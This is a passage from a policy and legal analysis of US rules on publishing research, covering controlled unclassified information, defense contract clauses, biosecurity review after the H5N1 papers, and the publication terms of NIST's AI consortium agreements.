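NSDD-189 rests on the idea that unclassified fundamental research is safe enough to leave open. Jeremy Ison, then chief of staff to the Energy Department's under secretary for science, challenged that idea before a House committee in July 2026. He testified that "unclassified does not always mean low risk," especially in fields that strategic competitors have made national priorities (Ison 2026, *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison*). The department uses a risk matrix for unclassified technologies such as AI and quantum information science to choose controls on work with foreigners.

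Much of the political pressure comes from Congress. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party identified about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. More than 700 of them involved institutions affiliated with China's defense research and industrial base. The committee criticized officials who held that research should stay open if it was fundamental and neither controlled nor classified. It also described a case in which joint research on nitrogen allegedly contributed to Chinese work on high-yield explosives and nuclear weapons.

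The count shows that these collaborations were common, but it does not measure how much military benefit China gained from them. Anyone in China can read a published paper, whether or not a Chinese scientist co-wrote it. The stronger security argument is that collaborators learn from working together, for example about failed experiments, laboratory technique and unpublished results. Restricting partnerships would address that problem more directly than reviewing manuscripts.

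The Pentagon has so far mostly followed that approach. In a memorandum dated January 7, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, tightened the rules on awards. The Department of War announced that it would stop fundamental research assistance awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. According to the American Institute of Physics, the ban also covers entities with a documented history of patent or intellectual property theft. Each year, officials must spot-check every fundamental research award that has security conditions, and at least 25% of the others.

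Later in the year, the Department of War (2026) ordered 30 American academic institutions to audit their ties with foreign entities of concern. To remain eligible for future federal research funding, the institutions had to report by August 31, 2026, and end problematic partnerships where necessary. The same month, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) endorsed the funding ban and called for automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. It also called for less overclassification.

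These measures give officials more control over who receives money and who works with whom, but they do not create a general duty to submit papers for approval. A researcher at an audited university can still publish unclassified results if the award has no publication restriction, although the university may have to end the partnership that produced them.

A U.S. House discussion draft from May 2026, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would come closer to regulating papers. It would bar anyone from using federal award money for research collaboration with entities on US restricted lists or individuals associated with them. Its definition of collaboration includes co-authorship, data sharing and joint supervision of students. An agency head could waive the ban in a particular case, but would have to notify Congress within 30 days. The bill would not stop an American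 team from publishing its results alone, but it could stop the team from writing the paper with a scientist at a listed Chinese university.

Universities have objected to broad bans of this kind. An earlier bill, the SAFE Research Act, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborated with certain entities controlled by foreign adversaries. Its sponsor, John Moolenaar, said such collaborations strengthen China's military at American taxpayers' expense, citing his committee's investigations, including the one into Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners. In October 2025 AAU and APLU asked congressional negotiators to strike the act from the annual defense bill because they believed it would set back American research. According to AIP, they accepted in their letter that security requires banning some collaborations but argued that Americans benefit from others, including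 work with China on global health and fundamental knowledge. Congress left the act out of the final bill for fiscal year 2026, AIP reported.

The disagreement is partly about the breadth of the lists. A ban on joint work with a weapons laboratory would affect few university scientists, but a ban on anyone "associated with" a listed institution could cover a mathematician at a large university because an engineering department there works for the military. Universities also face legal risk. Mayer Brown warns that adding conditions to awards increases exposure under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from recipients that knowingly make false claims for payment.

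### Civilian grants

Publication is the default for civilian research grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes federal policy on basic and applied research as generally encouraging openness, with restrictions for classified work and some export-controlled information. The National Science Foundation expects its grantees to publish significant findings promptly. In its standard terms, it asks them to acknowledge its support and state that the views are their own, but not to get its approval. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires grantees to make their peer-reviewed papers free to read.

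A professor who studies model interpretability on an ordinary National Science Foundation grant can therefore post a paper on the day it is ready. The professor should still read the award, because an agency can add special terms, as in the NIH contract behind *Stanford v. Sullivan* and the 1980 dispute over cryptography grants. Civilian agencies are also adding security conditions. In higher-risk technology areas, the Energy Department now asks researchers to disclose up to ten years of foreign connections, according to Ison. These disclosures affect eligibility for funding but do not let the department block papers.

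### The H5N1 papers and biological risk

Biology is the main exception to the relaxed approach in civilian grants. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

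In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as a request. It had funded the work but not classified it, and the panel had no power to stop the journals. Officials tried to design a system that would give the full papers only to people who needed them, but could not make one work in time.

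The panel reconsidered revised versions in March 2012. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. The Dutch government had more leverage than the American one, because it required Fouchier to get an export license before sending the revised manuscript to *Science*. It granted the license in April.

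The case showed that the US government could do little about an unclassified paper at the end of a project. A policy of March 2012 therefore moved the review earlier. It covered "dual use research of concern," life science research that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm, and at first applied only to seven types of experiment with 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Funding agencies had to identify such projects and agree on ways to reduce the risk. If that was not enough, they could classify the research, end the funding or ask the researchers to redact a paper voluntarily. As under NSDD-189, classification was the only compulsory control on the results.

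A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to set up review committees and send the funding agency a plan for reducing the risk, which could cover how the researchers would communicate their results. An institution that took federal life science money also had to apply the policy to its privately funded work on the listed agents. Institutions that failed to comply could lose federal funding.

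In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy, which combined these rules with oversight of experiments that might make pathogens more likely to cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order required officials to replace or revise the 2024 policy within 120 days. It also required them to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is research that could cause serious harm by making an infectious agent or toxin more dangerous or more transmissible. The suspension was to last at least until the new policy was ready.

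The order did not itself repeal the 2024 policy, and the deadline for a replacement passed in September 2025 without one. A grantee therefore has to check the 2024 text, its award terms and its agency's notices, which may suspend a project that the older policy would have allowed under a risk plan. The order also increased the penalty for a violation by letting an agency bar the recipient from federal life science grants for up to five years. It mainly restricts experiments and does not require scientists to get every biology paper approved.

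### AI models of biology

The biological research policies only partly cover AI models. The 2024 policy required reviews of work with biological agents and toxins. It encouraged institutions to watch for computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent, but did not require them to review such models. Trump's order defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research "on an infectious agent or toxin," which is a poor fit for training a model on published genetic sequences.

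Suppose a university uses an NIH grant to train a model that predicts how changes to a flu protein affect its shape. On the most natural reading of the policies, training the model is not an experiment with an infectious agent, and releasing the paper or the model weights does not require approval under them. If the team then uses the model's predictions to choose changes, builds a virus with them and tests whether it spreads more easily, the policies plainly cover that laboratory work. The funding agency could stop the work, and a plan to reduce its risk could also cover what the team publishes about it.

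These grant conditions do not apply to a private AI company that takes no federal life science money and does no such experiments. They depend on funding and laboratory work, so they would not cover the company even if its biological model were more capable than the university's.

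## When does AI research become controlled unclassified information?

AI research becomes controlled unclassified information (CUI) if it has a link to the government and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect that kind of information. Research under a government contract usually has that link, so most disputes are about whether such a rule covers the information. An official can't make research CUI just by labeling it.

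### The law behind the label

President Barack Obama created the CUI system in November 2010 with Executive Order 13556, printed in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010). Agencies had been using more than 100 markings of their own, such as "for official use only" and "sensitive but unclassified," often under policies the public could not see. In the order, Obama called this an "inefficient, confusing patchwork." The National Archives runs the CUI system, and its detailed rule, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), became part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

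The order gave agencies no new power to withhold information, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out. An agency can designate information only if some other authority already lets the agency protect it. Indirect authority is enough, such as a statute providing that an agency "may" release a certain type of record, which implies that the agency may also refuse. The order forbids officials to designate information if there is significant doubt about whether it qualifies.

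The National Archives keeps a public online registry of every approved category of controlled unclassified information, with the legal basis and correct marking for each. Agencies may not use any other category. A researcher who doubts a label can therefore ask which category it refers to, look up the law and check whether that law covers the research.

The registry divides CUI into two types. Information is "CUI Basic" if the underlying law lets agencies protect it but doesn't specify how, in which case a uniform set of controls applies. It is "CUI Specified" if the law contains its own handling instructions, which holders must follow, with the basic controls filling any gaps. For example, a law that let only US citizens see certain technical data would make the data CUI Specified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the controls for CUI Specified may be stricter than the basic ones or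 simply different, so the label does not mean that the information is more sensitive.

### Who can apply the label

Designation means deciding that a particular item falls into a registry category, and an executive branch agency has to make or approve that decision. A contractor may mark its own report as CUI if its contract requires it to, but it can't turn its private trade secrets into CUI by marking them.

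Each page of a document that contains CUI should carry a banner with "CUI" or "CONTROLLED." The first page must identify the agency that designated the information, and where feasible the agency must give a date or event that will end the protection. The rule encourages agencies to mark individual paragraphs and tables but doesn't require it. If only one table in a research paper is protected and the draft has no such markings, the authors may not be able to tell which parts they are free to publish.

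Officials may not use the CUI label to hide illegality, negligence or anything else that would embarrass the government. Old labels such as "for official use only" no longer have any effect. But information that qualifies as CUI needs protection even if nobody has marked it, so researchers can't assume they may publish an unmarked file from an agency.

### Why the handling rules work as a publication ban

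The CUI rule covers how people store, share and destroy information. It has no procedure for reviewing manuscripts and no general ban on publishing. But before sharing CUI, a holder must reasonably expect that every recipient has a "lawful Government purpose" for receiving it, meaning an activity that the US government authorizes or recognizes. A holder cannot reasonably expect that of everyone who might read a conference paper or download a dataset. Publishing CUI without the agency's permission is therefore almost always an unauthorized disclosure.

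Controlled unclassified information (CUI) can remain controlled after it is rewritten, because the rule counts restating or paraphrasing it as a "re-use" of the original. If an agency gives a laboratory a protected list of weaknesses in the laboratory's chatbot, the laboratory's own summary of that list can still be CUI.

Only the agency that designated information as CUI may further restrict who can receive it, using limits from an approved list, such as a ban on sharing with foreign nationals. A prime contractor that wants to bar a university's foreign students from CUI has to ask the agency first, unless the law behind that category of CUI already excludes them.

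These duties bind outsiders only through agreements. If an agency has to share CUI without one, it must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protecting the information. A company that receives a warning about a software flaw this way has no binding duty under the CUI rule, although another law may restrict what it does with the warning.

### The categories closest to AI research

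Much military AI work could count as controlled technical information, for example the code for a model that recognizes submarines from sonar recordings. A related category covers export-controlled information. Export rules apply to a company's own technology whether or not it is CUI, but the CUI label adds requirements for storing and sharing information that the company holds for an agency.

A third category covers weaknesses in information systems. It could include researchers' records of which of their attacks worked against an agency's AI assistant. The government has reason to keep such records private until it has fixed the weaknesses, and sometimes afterwards if other systems share them.

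Proprietary business information works differently, because the label protects the company that supplied it and doesn't stop that company from publishing its own copy.

Stony Brook University's *Government Information* tells researchers not to assume that all nonpublic government information is CUI. It distinguishes CUI from "federal contract information," which someone provides or generates under a federal contract and which the government does not intend to release. Federal contract information can need basic cybersecurity even when it fits no CUI registry category. Georgia Tech's *FAQs — Academic Research Security Compliance and Risk Mitigation* says that limits on foreign researchers don't prove that a project involves CUI either, since they may come from an agency's own policy.

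### An example: one project in four parts

Suppose the Navy hires a company to measure how well the company's language model finds flaws in ship maintenance software. The company had already trained the model with its own money. The Navy supplies 2,000 samples of code with known flaws, marked as CUI in the category for system weaknesses. The company runs the model on the samples, reports the scores to the Navy and drafts a paper on its testing method, which it developed before the contract.

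| Part of the project | Is it CUI? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No, because the company made them for itself and keeps them in its own systems | Training the model further on the Navy's samples |
| The test set | Yes, if the law behind the category covers it | A decision by the Navy to release it |
| The scores | Possibly, because the company produced them for the Navy, but a law must also cover them | How much the scores reveal about particular ships or flaws |
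| The paper on the method | No, if it describes only the company's earlier work | Adding Navy samples or protected scores |

The scores are the hardest part to categorize. Reporting that the model found 71% of the flaws on average reveals little about any ship, but a table of its success rate for each onboard system could show an attacker which flaws automated tools are likely to miss. The company should ask the Navy to decide on each level of detail separately, because a single label on the whole report would also cover the harmless average.

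The weights could become controlled information if the company trains the model on the Navy's samples. Language models can memorize training data, so someone with the new weights might be able to extract protected code. The company would also have made the new version for the Navy. The safest course is to keep that version separate from the company's commercial model.

The company could repeat the experiment on public code for the published paper. That version would contain nothing from the Navy, but the defense disclosure clause could still apply if the contract includes it.

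### How the protection ends

Agencies should remove CUI controls as soon as practicable once information no longer needs them. The controls can end automatically on a date printed on the document, when the underlying law stops requiring them, or when the agency releases the information to the public. A leak does not end them. Anyone authorized to hold the information can also ask the agency to remove the controls.

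Removing the controls, which officials call "decontrol," ends only the duties under the CUI system and does not authorize publication. In the Navy example, if the contract includes the disclosure clause, the company would need both decontrol and the contracting officer's approval before publishing the scores.

A researcher who thinks that a label is wrong can challenge it:

1. The researcher notifies the agency that supplied the information, which passes the challenge on if a different agency designated it.
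2. The designating agency acknowledges the challenge, gives an expected timetable and lets the researcher explain why the label is wrong. Authorized holders may challenge anonymously, and the agency must protect challengers from retaliation.
3. If the researcher disagrees with the answer, either side can refer the dispute to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives.
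4. Either side can appeal the director's decision to the president through the Office of Management and Budget.

The researcher has to keep protecting the information while a challenge is pending. The rule requires a "timely" response but sets no deadline, and it gives challengers no right they can enforce in court. A challenge is therefore more useful for settling how a long project will work than for clearing a paper in time for a conference deadline next month.

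### What defense contractors must do

Defense contracts impose these duties through clause 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. Covered defense information is controlled technical information or other CUI that the Pentagon supplies for a contract, or that the contractor collects, develops or stores in support of the work. A contractor can therefore produce covered information itself, even if the Pentagon supplied none.

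The clause kept its number and main duties in the 2026 overhaul of the defense regulations, according to JD Supra. It does not apply to contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. Other contractors that hold covered information must secure their systems and report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering them. They must also include the clause in subcontracts that involve covered information, so a university that tests models for a defense company may have the same duties as the company.

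Defense contractors that handle controlled unclassified information must meet the 110 security requirements in the second revision of Special Publication 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The requirements cover areas including who can log in and how the organization encrypts data and responds to an attack. Open university networks rarely meet them all, so a laboratory may need a separate computing system for the project, which makes it harder to work with visitors or share code.

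A contractor that stores or processes covered information in an outside cloud must use a provider that meets security requirements equivalent to the government's FedRAMP Moderate standard. If a researcher pastes a covered code sample into an ordinary commercial chatbot, the sample goes to the provider's servers, and the researcher may have breached the clause without publishing anything.

### Certification and the July 2026 suspension

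The Pentagon used to rely heavily on contractors' own statements that they met the standard. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check those statements. The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. From November 10, 2026, the second phase would have required many contractors with CUI to pass an assessment by an outside firm.

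Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), Davies attributed the suspension in a memorandum to prohibitive costs and a severe shortage of assessors, which were driving small businesses and new entrants away from defense work. The department told contracting officers to amend active solicitations and to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts at the next option period or scheduled modification. Officials may still require self-assessments, and the government will conduct some assessments itself.

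The suspension changed how the Pentagon checks compliance, but contractors must still meet the standard, report incidents and keep CUI out of their publications. A research group that stopped protecting its data in July because of the suspension would be in breach.

The department then asked contractors for comments and received more than 1,100 responses (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). More than half supported the pause. EDUCAUSE, the universities' technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). By late October, a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

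### The Georgia Tech case

An institution that makes a false statement about its security in a self-assessment can be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. The act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In 2022 Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, who had worked on cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, brought such a case against the university. The Justice Department joined the case and filed its own complaint in August 2024.

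The case concerned contracts with the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, at Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab, which does cybersecurity research. The Justice Department alleged that the lab had no security plan until at least February 2020 and did not run antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. It also alleged that in December 2020 Georgia Tech gave the Pentagon a false security score of 98 out of 110 for its whole campus. According to the complaint, the score was for a "fictitious" computing environment rather than any real system that would hold defense information.

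Georgia Tech asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the laboratory was doing fundamental research and that the government had told it the work needed no cybersecurity restrictions. It also pointed out that nobody had stolen any data. If Georgia Tech was right about the research, the laboratory may have had no covered defense information to protect. But that would not fully answer the allegation about the score, which concerned what the university had told the Pentagon.

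The parties settled on September 30, 2025. Georgia Tech Research Corporation, the affiliate that handles the university's research contracts, agreed to pay $875,000, of which Craig and Koza received $201,250. The settlement included no finding of liability, so it does not show whether the research was fundamental. Pennsylvania State University had paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle similar allegations about 15 contracts with the Pentagon or NASA.

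In the Georgia Tech case, the status of the research affected both whether the researchers could publish and how they had to secure their computers. The government did not accuse the laboratory of publishing anything improper. A university that considers a project open should not sign a cybersecurity clause on the assumption that the clause will never apply.

Georgia Tech now tells researchers who disagree with a CUI label to ask the sponsor for the exact category and subcategory. If the sponsor can't supply them, the researchers work with the university's administrators to request a fundamental research exemption.

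### The proposed rule for all federal contracts

Civilian agencies do not yet have a standard CUI clause for their contracts. The council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for federal contracts, proposed one in January 2025 as FAR Case 2017-016. It published a revised version on June 23, 2026, as part of its wider overhaul of the regulation. The proposal is now FAR Case 2026-001, according to Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment on FAR CUI* (2026). It was still pending in October, when procurement lawyers interviewed for Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (2026) said a final rule could come by the end of the year.

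Under the proposal, an agency would have to list the CUI in each contract on a standard form, so a company could see what it had to protect before signing. If the company later found unmarked information that seemed to be CUI, it would have to tell the agency within 72 hours and protect the information until the contracting officer decided whether it was CUI. A single table that seemed to contain CUI could therefore delay a paper, even if the form didn't list that information.

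The revised definition may also leave more research outside CUI. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an exclusion for information that a contractor creates or possesses if no law, regulation or government policy specifically requires the contractor to control it. The present CUI rule also covers information that a law *permits* an agency to control. Read literally, the exclusion would therefore remove some contractor results that now count as CUI.

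A new restriction would prevent contractors from using data from the government for their own purposes, even if the data had no CUI marking, unless it was public or they had lawfully received it from someone else. For example, an AI company that processed an agency's records could not use them to train its commercial model.

AAU and four other higher education associations argued that the January 2025 version's exclusion for open research was too narrow, because it mentioned only science, technology and engineering and might leave out other fields. They also objected to making contractors identify unmarked CUI, since most university employees are not trained to recognize it. They called the eight-hour deadline for reporting problems unworkable for institutions without round-the-clock security staff. They warned that a security review of patent applications containing CUI could cause universities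 to lose their patent rights, because many countries give a patent to the first applicant.

The June draft meets some of these objections. It extends the reporting deadline to 72 hours, drops the duty to report suspected incidents and lets contractors adapt training to their own staff. But contractors would still have to watch for unmarked CUI. The universities had supported the January draft because it used the same version of the NIST standard as defense contracts. The June draft requires the third revision of that standard, while defense contracts still require the second, so a university with both kinds of contract may have to meet two versions at once.

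### Has CUI improved on the old labels?

On paper, CUI is clearly better than the system it replaced. In 2005, a researcher who received a document marked "sensitive but unclassified" might have had no way to find out what that meant or which law supported it. Researchers can now look up the category and challenge the label. Because unapproved markings are banned, an agency also can't invent a new type of secrecy for AI research without a legal basis.

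Agencies have been much less consistent in practice. In 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general found that defense offices had not ensured that documents and emails containing CUI carried the required markings. An industry source told Starks that many contractors don't know exactly what CUI is "despite their best efforts," and that agencies don't always mark it clearly. In *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, Kyzer (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about who is responsible for identifying protected information.

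Most of this evidence concerns missing or inconsistent markings, so it does not show how often agencies label information that no law protects. Over-marking is probably common because officials have more to fear from a leak than from an unnecessary label. Under the order, officials should leave information undesignated when they have significant doubt, but a researcher with the same doubt has reason to treat it as controlled, since the absence of a marking is no defense. Both are likely to choose secrecy when the category is unclear. The proposed contract form could help by making agencies identify the information at the start, but only if they fill it in precisely.

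Research wrongly labeled CUI could soon be harder for the public to obtain. An agency can't now refuse a public-records request just because a document is CUI. It must decide whether a Freedom of Information Act exemption covers the content. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to let the defense secretary withhold CUI from such requests, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). With that power, the Pentagon could withhold a research report because it was CUI, even if no existing exemption covered the content.

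## What do cooperative research agreements say about publishing?

No federal law sets standard publication terms for a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The statute behind these agreements mainly limits what the government may reveal about its partner. The partner's freedom to publish depends on the agreement it signs, and the terms vary widely. A company that works with an Energy Department laboratory may be free to publish 30 days after showing the laboratory its draft. NIST's December 2023 template for its AI consortium required members to hold their results until the consortium's collective results were public.

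### What the statute protects

Congress authorized cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) for government-run laboratories in 1986 and for contractor-run laboratories in 1989. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, the laboratory and its partner may each contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property and other resources, and the partner may also contribute money. In an AI project, NIST might supply measurement scientists and a test, while a company supplies engineers and access to a model. The statute's definition of a CRADA excludes procurement contracts, so the defense disclosure clause does not automatically apply to one.

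The statute most strongly protects the partner's own secrets. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from the partner during the research. This rule has no time limit and leaves officials no discretion.

For up to five years, the laboratory's director may protect information that the joint research produces from dissemination, including under the Freedom of Information Act, if it would have been a trade secret or confidential business information had it come from the partner. At a contractor-run laboratory, the agency makes this decision. If NIST scientists discover the settings at which a company's model is cheapest to run, for example, the director could probably withhold that finding, because the company would have kept it secret. The director could not use this power to withhold a flaw in a public benchmark, because the flaw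 would not be a trade secret or confidential business information.

In 2021, Congress added a longer period of up to 30 years, which an agency can authorize if the information, such as nuclear technology, could reasonably need that long to reach the market. Both periods serve commercial purposes. An official who fears that a result would help attackers needs another legal basis to withhold it, unless the result also qualifies as confidential business information.

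None of these provisions requires the partner to submit a manuscript or lets the agency veto one. If the agency wants control over the partner's papers, it has to write that control into the agreement, and its main opportunity to do so is before signing. It has 30 days to review a CRADA that a contractor-run laboratory proposes, and it can reserve the same period for agreements from its own laboratories.

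### The consortium's 2023 template

NIST used a CRADA to set up its largest AI collaboration. In its notice of November 2, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, NIST invited companies, universities and nonprofits to help develop ways of measuring AI safety, and promised that the work would be "open and transparent." It received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, and the consortium eventually included more than 280 organizations. Selected members had to sign a CRADA unless the law barred them.

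Under Article 4.5 of the December 2023 template, a member may not disclose its results outside the consortium until the collective results are public. Members have 30 days to check for proprietary information. Once the collective results are public, each member may publish its own.

These terms delay publication but do not give NIST a veto over conclusions. Until the collective release, a member can show its findings to other members, some of whom may be competitors, but not to journalists, customers or outside conference reviewers. After the release, it can publish a paper that disagrees with the collective report.

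The 30-day check protects companies whose models or data appear in the results. It concerns proprietary information, so a company can't use it to remove a finding just for being embarrassing. The distinction is not always clear, though, because a company could argue that an unpublished error rate for an unreleased product is confidential business information. Its argument would be stronger if it had supplied the product on confidential terms.

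A member must wait to publish until NIST releases the collective results, which has no fixed date. The 30-day limit applies only to the members' check, not to NIST's work on the collective report, so a slow or abandoned report could delay a member's paper indefinitely. A member that needs certainty should ask NIST to agree in writing to a date after which the member may publish alone.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often this has happened. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The consortium may have produced few collective results, or it may have produced results but kept poor public records of where they came from.

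Article 4.6 leaves national-security tests of specific models to separate agreements. A member that helps NIST study better ways to write biology questions is working under Article 4.5. If NIST then wants to test whether that member's newest model can help someone make a weapon, the two need another agreement. Its publication terms may be quite different, as may those in CAISI's agreements with frontier developers.

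Article 7.6 covers exports separately. Permission to publish under Article 4.5 is not an export license, and the export rules can apply before publication, when a member shares unpublished technology with a foreign member or employee. The fundamental research exemption expressly allows certain temporary reviews, but waiting for a collective report is not one of them. A member could argue that the exemption still applies because the wait serves neither a proprietary nor a national security purpose. That is a good argument, but a member whose technology is on the control list would be unwise to rely on it without advice.

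A member that resigns from the consortium may still have to wait before publishing. Confidentiality duties in research agreements commonly survive termination, and the member's results still came from consortium work. Before publishing early, a departing member should check which articles survive and get NIST's written consent.

### An example: finished in March, published in October

In a hypothetical example, researchers at a university that joined under the 2023 terms measure how often five language models change their answers to medical questions when a user rephrases them. They do this work for a consortium project and finish on March 10.

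That week they can send the results to NIST and to the other members. They can't post a preprint, and they have to skip a conference with a May deadline because its reviewers are outside the consortium. In June, a hospital that uses one of the models asks the researchers whether it is reliable. They can point to earlier public research, but they need NIST's agreement before revealing their own figures.

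NIST circulates a collective report in September. During the 30-day check, a company points out that one paragraph describes an unreleased filter in its model. NIST removes the paragraph and publishes the report on October 12. The university can post its own paper the same day, with its full results and its own interpretation, but it must leave out the description of the filter because its right to publish its own results does not cover another member's secrets.

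The researchers have waited seven months, and developers may have replaced several of the models in that time. The paper may therefore be more useful as a record of the method than as advice to the hospital. If the university had run the same test on its own budget before joining, Article 4.5 probably would not cover those earlier results, and the university could have published them in March.

### The 2026 relaunch

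On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus toward measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment to their CRADAs. The consortium now has six task groups, including one that writes early drafts of testing standards and one that works with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, on the weaknesses of language models. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

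National-security research will again have separate terms. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), NIST alone will decide who joins the national-security research groups and will impose additional security requirements on them. NIST planned to settle the requirements for classified work after the launch.

The amended agreement does not appear to be public, though NIST says it makes the template available to qualifying applicants. It is unclear whether the amended version still includes Article 4.5, so a member has to check its own copy.

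NIST told members in its *AI Consortium FAQs*, posted on July 29, 2026, that a new restriction in the amended CRADA limits "what members can say publicly about the Consortium" to a set text. In that text, the member states that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new science of AI measurement. The member also states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product, and refers readers to two Federal Register notices. NIST told members to make no further public statements and said it would take unspecified "appropriate action" against those that did. On social media, members may repost only material that originally came from NIST.

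The restriction appears in an answer about LinkedIn posts and branding, so NIST probably wants to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement. That aim is reasonable, but read literally, the restriction would also stop a member from publicly saying that a task group had never met, that the member disagreed with the consortium's priorities or that it had resigned in protest. Whether the government can attach such a condition to membership is partly a constitutional question.

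The older rules were looser, at least as NIST explained them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), last updated in June 2025, contained no rule on members' public statements and repeated the promise of open and transparent work. NIST kept most of the sentence containing this promise on its current page for applicants but left out the words "open and transparent."

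NIST also changed its description of the consortium's purpose. By October 20, 2026, the applicants' page described the goal as measurement methods to promote "super intelligence," while the set text in the July FAQ still referred to the development and use of AI. A member that used NIST's newer wording to describe the work would depart from the set text, unless it was reposting NIST's own announcement.

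### What the amendment binds members to do

The set text and the clearance of op-eds have different legal standing. According to NIST, the amended CRADA itself limits members to the set text, so that limit binds any member that signed the amendment. In the FAQ, NIST asks members that plan to publish "an external piece, such as an Op-Ed" to send in the draft, which consortium staff and the public affairs office will "review and clear." NIST does not attribute this procedure to the CRADA.

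Guidance on a website ordinarily can't add a duty to a signed contract. Unless the amendment also requires clearance, a member that publishes an op-ed without it has probably not breached its agreement by that alone. The member could still breach the agreement if the op-ed describes the consortium in words other than the set text. It might also damage its relationship with NIST, which may matter more to a small company than a contract claim.

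The two instructions seem to conflict, because members who may use only the set text would have nothing else to submit for clearance. Clearance probably lets a member say more than the set text allows. NIST sets no deadline or standard for its decision. It also does not limit "external piece" to writing about the consortium, although the question follows two others about public messaging. A cautious communications office might therefore submit every article on AI policy, including those the contract does not cover.

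Research results are a separate matter, because the set text governs statements about the consortium. Three sentences from one hypothetical paper show the difference:

- "The model changed its answer in 14% of cases" is a research result. The agreement's publication clause determines when the member may release it.
- "We did this work in the NIST AI Consortium" is a statement about the consortium. The member should replace it with the set text or ask for clearance.
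- "The consortium's members agreed that current medical tests are unreliable" is a statement about the consortium and may also reveal collective results. The member should not publish it without checking both rules.

If Article 4.5 is still in force, the university in the example would have to wait until October and check its acknowledgments section. Without Article 4.5 or a similar term, it could publish the 14% figure in March, but it would still have to use the set text if it mentioned the consortium.

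The rules may also affect individual scientists. Only organizations can join the consortium, but NIST requires each organization's CRADA to name everyone who contributes, even informally. A named scientist who writes an op-ed at home is not necessarily a party to the agreement, but the scientist's employer is, and it may require its staff to follow the same rules.

### The OpenMined agreement

CAISI, the testing body within NIST, has also signed CRADAs with single partners. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for computing on data that its owners can't share. The two will study how to evaluate an AI system while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. For instance, a hospital could let an evaluator test a model on patient records without handing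 over the records.

In the March 27 announcement, NIST said the research would inform voluntary standards and best practices, but it gave no publication terms. OpenMined might have to wait for CAISI to release joint results, as consortium members did, or it might only have to let CAISI review a draft. The difference matters to OpenMined because it builds open-source tools, and a broad enough delay clause could cover new code as well as papers.

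The subject of the research also does not determine what can be published. OpenMined could publish a method for protecting confidential data without publishing any of the data. But if it demonstrated the method on a company's private model, the company's terms could restrict publication of the scores.

### National laboratories and AI companies

The Energy Department's laboratories usually work from standard terms, which show what a partner might have to accept. One example is the department's *Stevenson-Wydler (15 USC 3710a) Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2019), a model agreement for contractor-run laboratories. Under its terms, neither side has to keep the project's information secret unless a listed restriction applies.

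Before either the company or the laboratory publishes, it must give the other a chance to review the work. The reviewer has 30 days to send written objections "to be considered by the publishing Party," but that clause does not require the publishing party to accept them.

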